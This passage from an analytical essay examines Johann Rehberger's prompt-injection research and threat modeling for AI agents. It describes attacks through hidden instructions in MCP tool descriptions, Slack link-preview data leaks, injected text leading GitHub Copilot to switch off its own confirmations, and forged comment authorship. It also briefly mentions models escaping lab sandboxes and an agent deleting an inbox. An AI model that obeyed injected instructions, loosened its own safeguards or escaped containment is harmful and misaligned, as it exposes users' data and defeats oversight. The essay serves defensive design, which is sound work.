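*Trust No AI* is a collection of one researcher's successes. It does not record how many products Rehberger tested without finding a flaw, or how often each attack failed, so a designer cannot use it to estimate risk. The blog posts do mention the unreliable web page attack on memory, and a demonstration that stopped working in July 2024 until Rehberger found a workaround. Public attack competitions include failures in their results, and Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two of them succeeded, though these results do not carry over to commercial products.

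The paper also classifies effects and gives little detail about technique. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 classification schemes with their own, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. They found construction in only three places in Rehberger's paper: the instructions aimed at a chosen reader, the invisible characters, and one example of an attack text. A red team could therefore cover all sixteen scenarios with one style of injection and learn little about other styles. This matters less to a designer, who has more control over links and tools than over an attacker's wording. The survey gives some support to Rehberger's emphasis, since in many of the thirteen real incidents it covered, the decisive trick was how the text arrived or how the application displayed it.

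It is harder to establish whether threat modeling finds more flaws. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, came closest to measuring this. They gave diagrams of two deliberately flawed applications to ThreMoLIA, by then a working tool, and to the Microsoft tool that Rehberger had used for Husky AI. An expert checked which of the 70 known flaws matched a threat on each tool's list. ThreMoLIA's best configuration covered 65. Microsoft's tool covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in a banking application's AI support feature.

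That result suggests a general STRIDE tool can overlook an entire class of problems, but it overstates ThreMoLIA's lead. The best configuration combined two runs and used extra documentation. With only the diagrams, ThreMoLIA covered 53 flaws. Adamov and colleagues also tested their own tool, used just two applications, and did not count irrelevant threats, so producing a very long list would not lower a tool's score.

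Two other studies address narrower questions. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) describes a case where a threat model predicted indirect prompt injection and mitigations then cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 15%. The drop measures the effect of the mitigations, and most reviewers would have predicted that threat by 2026 anyway. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two versions of STRIDE in the car industry, where teams found 3 and 2.6 correct threats per hour. Neither study had a comparison group that did no threat modeling, and no published study appears to have tested Rehberger's approach against such a group.

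## 2025 and 2026: agents that act with many tools

An agent is an LLM application in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one, often many times before it reports back to the user. To fix a bug, a coding agent might read the bug report, search the project's files, edit a few of them and run the tests. Rehberger's questions still apply to such a system, but the diagram has to include much more.

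Each file, web page and test result that the agent reads goes into the prompt, so each is a possible entry point for an attack. The agent may also be able to reach passwords and keys. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the spread of assistants with access to a user's computer, files and online services, such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. Agents also have more ways to send data out. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides for a December talk, Rehberger (2025) lists five ways that the coding agent Devin could leak secrets: images, shell commands, its web tool, its connections to other services, and a tool that opens a port on its machine to the internet.

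By mid-2025, most AI systems asked the user for approval before calling a tool. An agent that stops fifty times to ask for permission saves its user little work, and Rehberger suspected that many users were turning these requests off over time.

The slides summarize the resulting attacks as a chain of three links: a prompt injection, a confused deputy and a tool call that needs no approval. Designers cannot reliably prevent the injection, so they have to break the chain at a later link.

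### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLM applications to outside tools and data. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic. Soria Parra and Li (2025) explain in *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* that MCP aims to let people outside the original development team extend an application. In a threat model, each extension crosses a trust boundary.

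A program called an MCP server provides the tools. The application requests a list of them, and the server returns each tool's name, description and parameters. The application adds this information to the prompt, because the model can only choose tools described there. When the model calls a tool, the result also goes into the prompt.

Embrace The Red's *MCP*, from May 2025, shows that a tool's description can be an entry point for injected instructions, as a tool's result already obviously was. Rehberger built a server with a single harmless tool, which displayed a message of the day, and added a sentence to its description that asked the model to tell a pirate joke and make no tool call. Claude complied, so a log of tool calls would have been empty even though the server had changed the conversation. Rehberger jokes that MCP could stand for "Model Control Protocol". He got similar results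 in GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor, and in ChatGPT's actions, which do not use MCP.

Rehberger recommends reading a tool's code and description before connecting it, and preferring servers from the company whose product they connect to. But a description can contain instructions that a reader can't see. Rehberger hid instructions in a tool description using the same invisible characters he had used against Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Claude followed them even though its interface displayed nothing unusual. Anthropic had known about the invisible characters for more than fourteen months and had not considered them a security vulnerability.

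A server can also offer a safe-looking tool and redefine it after the user approves it, an attack Willison highlights as a "rug pull". An application could guard against this by storing the tool's approved description and asking the user again if it changes, much as Husky AI's web server checked the fingerprint of its model file.

Claude asked for permission before calling a server's tools, but not before using Anthropic's own tools, such as search. Rehberger thought that asking for permission made large-scale attacks much harder. He also advises companies to check whether their logs can connect an agent's actions to a particular person. This concerns repudiation, which the confidentiality, integrity and availability triad leaves out.

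### The Slack connector

Anthropic published several example servers when it introduced MCP, including one that let an agent read and post messages in Slack. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, from June 2025, reports that this server used neither of the two settings that Rehberger had published in August 2024 to prevent the link preview leak.

The server allowed a company to restrict the agent to one private channel, which is a sensible use of least privilege. This restriction controls who can read the agent's messages, but it doesn't stop Slack from fetching a preview of any link in them, and that request can carry private data out of the company. Even a careful administrator could have missed this and let the agent post without supervision, since only colleagues would see the messages.

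Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later and did not plan to patch it. Rehberger could not tell whether his report was the reason for the archiving. People were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger gave it 7.5. The danger to a particular company depends on what else its agent can read and whether strangers can put text where the agent will read it.

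The company that designed the protocol released this connector as an example for other developers, but one connector cannot show how the whole industry was doing. According to the abstract of a talk Rehberger gave in March 2026, in Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), new AI systems keep bringing back known kinds of flaws even where simple fixes exist.

### An agent that could change its own settings

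In August 2025 Rehberger published the Month of AI Bugs, a series on flaws in coding agents. Rehberger's paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) puts the total at over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities across several vendors. One of them, described in the Embrace The Red post *GitHub Copilot*, affected the agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

Copilot normally needed the developer's approval to run a command, but it could create and edit files in the project folder without approval, and it saved its edits immediately. One file in that folder held the editor's settings, including an experimental setting that turned off every confirmation. Instructions that an attacker planted in a source file or on a web page could therefore lead Copilot to change that setting and then run commands on the developer's computer. In STRIDE, this is elevation of privilege.

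The settings that restrict an agent are an asset that the agent should not be able to change. Rehberger found other files that needed the same protection, including those that define automatic tasks and those that list MCP servers. He also noticed that developers often use several agents on one project. Each agent's settings may be in the shared folder, so one agent could loosen the restrictions on another. A reviewer who drew a separate diagram for each agent would miss this risk.

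Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix on 12 August. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, had also found it. Rehberger preferred that a person approve each edit before the editor saved it.

In the post he writes that such flaws "should be easily caught during threat modeling". This is plausible, since reviewers using STRIDE would ask who can tamper with the settings file. But Microsoft invented STRIDE and still shipped the flaw, and Rehberger found similar ones in two other coding agents, AWS Kiro and Amp. No public record shows whether the teams skipped threat modeling or did it and missed the problem.

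Other vendors' responses varied. Anthropic took eleven days to fix a flaw in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let data leave without the user's approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of commands that the agent treated as safe. Amazon fixed a flaw in its Q Developer agent in twelve days but did not publish an advisory until October. Google had known since February 2024 that its Gemini models follow invisible instructions, but by December 2025 it had not addressed this in the models themselves.

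### "The Normalization of Deviance in AI"

In the Slack advisory, Rehberger used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people gradually let agents act unsupervised. He expanded on the idea in a December 2025 essay, "The Normalization of Deviance in AI". The phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how organizations come to treat ignoring safety rules as normal when nothing bad happens as a result.

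The essay's premise is that a model will not always follow its instructions, even when nobody is attacking it, and that an attacker makes this worse. Designers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted part of the system and check its output before it can affect anything else. In slides from the same month, Rehberger compares agents to potential malicious insiders, employees who may misuse their legitimate access, and tells designers to enforce "actual security boundaries". This extends his 2023 advice about chatbot replies to everything an agent does.

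Rehberger also argues that because agents usually work well, vendors and their customers relax and drop the checks. In a passage that Willison quotes, he writes that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Vaughan's best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had worried that the rubber O-rings sealing its booster rockets would fail in cold weather. According to the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, decision-makers overruled the engineers because of the launch schedule and because earlier flights had seemed successful despite eroded O-rings.

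The comparison works well in some respects, since vendors know that models can follow a stranger's instructions, are under pressure to release products, and have a growing record of uneventful use. But an agent's record is even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's, because an attacker can wait for a valuable target. Engineers could also see the erosion when they examined the O-rings after a flight, whereas a company may never notice that an agent has leaked its data.

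In other respects the comparison is too harsh. Unlike a failed launch, an agent's edits to a project under version control can usually be undone. Letting an agent make such edits unsupervised may be reasonable if it can't access the settings files. Rehberger also distinguishes between low-risk and high-impact uses in his advice on MCP.

An organization can learn something about the risk of accidents from uneventful use, as long as conditions stay the same. *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), a third-party summary of Rehberger's March 2026 talk, includes his example of an engineer at Meta whose agent worked fine on a test system but deleted an inbox after the engineer moved it to a real one. Like the O-rings, the agent failed under conditions that its earlier successes had not covered.

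Willison responded to the essay by asking whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm and made headlines. Vendors had fixed many of the flaws that Rehberger reported without waiting for such harm, but they were repairing individual products. Willison's question is about whether companies will accept slower or less capable agents.

Some of the attacks are no longer hypothetical. The program that Stanford (2026) published for a June security conference, where Rehberger gave a keynote, includes Palo Alto Networks research on injections observed on real websites. That summer, models also made headlines by escaping from the isolated environments in which AI labs were testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, applied Rehberger's phrase to these incidents and argued that the labs should be legally liable for the consequences.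 The incidents do not answer Willison's question, because the failure was in the labs' containment, not in how an application handled a stranger's text.

### Assuming that an attacker can call any tool

At the March 2026 talk, someone asked Rehberger where the best trust boundary was. According to the summary, he answered that designers should assume injected text can invoke any tool unless a control prevents it, and then work out the consequences. He also thought it was workable to stop an agent from using certain kinds of tools one after another. His December slides give similar advice under the heading "Assume Breach", a security term for planning as if an intruder were already inside.

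This makes threat modeling an agent fairly concrete. The reviewer goes through every tool, including the vendor's built-in ones, and assumes an attacker can call it with any input. For the Slack connector, the attacker could post any link to the private channel, so the reviewer would have to ask what Slack does with links. For Copilot, the attacker could write to any file in the project, including one that controlled the confirmations.

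The reviewer also does not need to estimate how often injections succeed, which changes with every new model. But the exercise works only if the reviewer knows the surrounding software well. Someone who had never heard of link previews could check every tool on the list and still approve the Slack connector.

### Stricter designs and what they cost

Rehberger's advice allows a designer to keep a dangerous combination of tools if the controls are good enough or the consequences are tolerable. David Brauchler, a security consultant at NCC Group, proposes the stricter rule that a model exposed to untrusted data should not touch sensitive resources at all. David C's strict version of least privilege has much the same effect.

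Willison (2025) credits Tim Kellogg with a way to apply such a rule to MCP. The developer labels a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text, and blue if it performs a critical action that an attacker should never be able to trigger. The agent then avoids mixing red and blue tools. Ordinary software can enforce this, so the protection does not depend on the model recognizing an attack.

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from mixing the colors. If they were kept separate, a coding agent could not read a stranger's bug report and then change the code, and an email assistant could not read a message and send the reply. A designer can recover some of this usefulness with the two-model isolation that Rehberger took from Willison. A free-form summary from the model that reads the untrusted text could carry the attacker's instructions. The isolation is therefore safest when that model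 can pass on only a number or a choice from a fixed list, which is too little information for many tasks.

The labels also have to be right. Posting to a private Slack channel looks harmless, so a developer could easily leave that tool without a blue label. So even a strict rule depends on the kind of knowledge about output channels that Rehberger has been collecting since 2023.

Another approach limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. In November 2026, Willison introduced an "external sandbox" for coding agents, which he developed with the research lab Prime Radiant. The code the agent executes runs in a sealed-off environment, while the agent stays outside. At the March conference, a speaker from the payments company Stripe presented a design that blocks the routes by which stolen data could leave. Two Google engineers, Neha Sharma and Nicolas Lidzborski, were on the Stanford program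 with a layered defense for the company's office software. All of these designs treat security as a property of the whole system, so the model does not have to resist every attack.

The table applies four kinds of control to the two cases above.

| Control | Slack connector | GitHub Copilot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Works if the person notices the data in the link | Works if the editor asks before saving a file | Many interruptions, which people learn to click through |
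| Untrusted text and critical actions never mix | Works if the developer has labeled posting as critical | Works if the developer has labeled file edits as critical | The agent cannot read a stranger's bug report and fix the bug |
| Commands run in a sandbox | No effect, because Slack fetches the link | Limits the damage to the sandbox | Extra setup, and tools outside the sandbox remain exposed |
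| The developer closes the specific route | Turn off link previews | Block edits to settings files | Little, but someone has to know about the route |

The most specific controls restrict an agent least, but they protect only against attack routes already discovered. General controls also cover unknown routes, but they take away more of what people want from an agent.

### Whether prompt injection remains unsolved

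If models could reliably ignore a stranger's instructions, few of these trade-offs would be necessary. Models have improved, and Rehberger mentions attacks that they often refuse. His invisible version of the Copilot attack, for example, was unreliable. But occasional success is enough for an attacker who can try again. The Stack reports that when Michael Stepankin of GitHub tested Copilot in 2025, even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, could be tricked reliably. He hoped that better models would eventually allow fewer confirmations, but did not think current models were good enough.

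Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). At Stanford that month, Milad Nasr of Anthropic presented work in which stronger attacks, adapted to the defenses, got past protections against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, concludes from an attack on AI security tools that the problem cannot be solved under the current design of language models. One successful attack cannot prove this, but the conclusion is consistent with David C's point that a model has no separate place for data.

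Even if agents resisted injected instructions better, a related problem would also remain. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) describes an attack that forges information. When coding agents read a discussion on GitHub, they use details about each comment's author to judge how far to trust the comment. The researchers found that a stranger could make a comment appear to come from one of the project's maintainers. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

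This could still deceive a model trained to ignore commands from strangers, because the model would attribute the comment to someone it should trust. GitHub identifies the comment's real author separately from the text, so the application could use that record to decide which tools the agent may call, without relying on the model's judgment.
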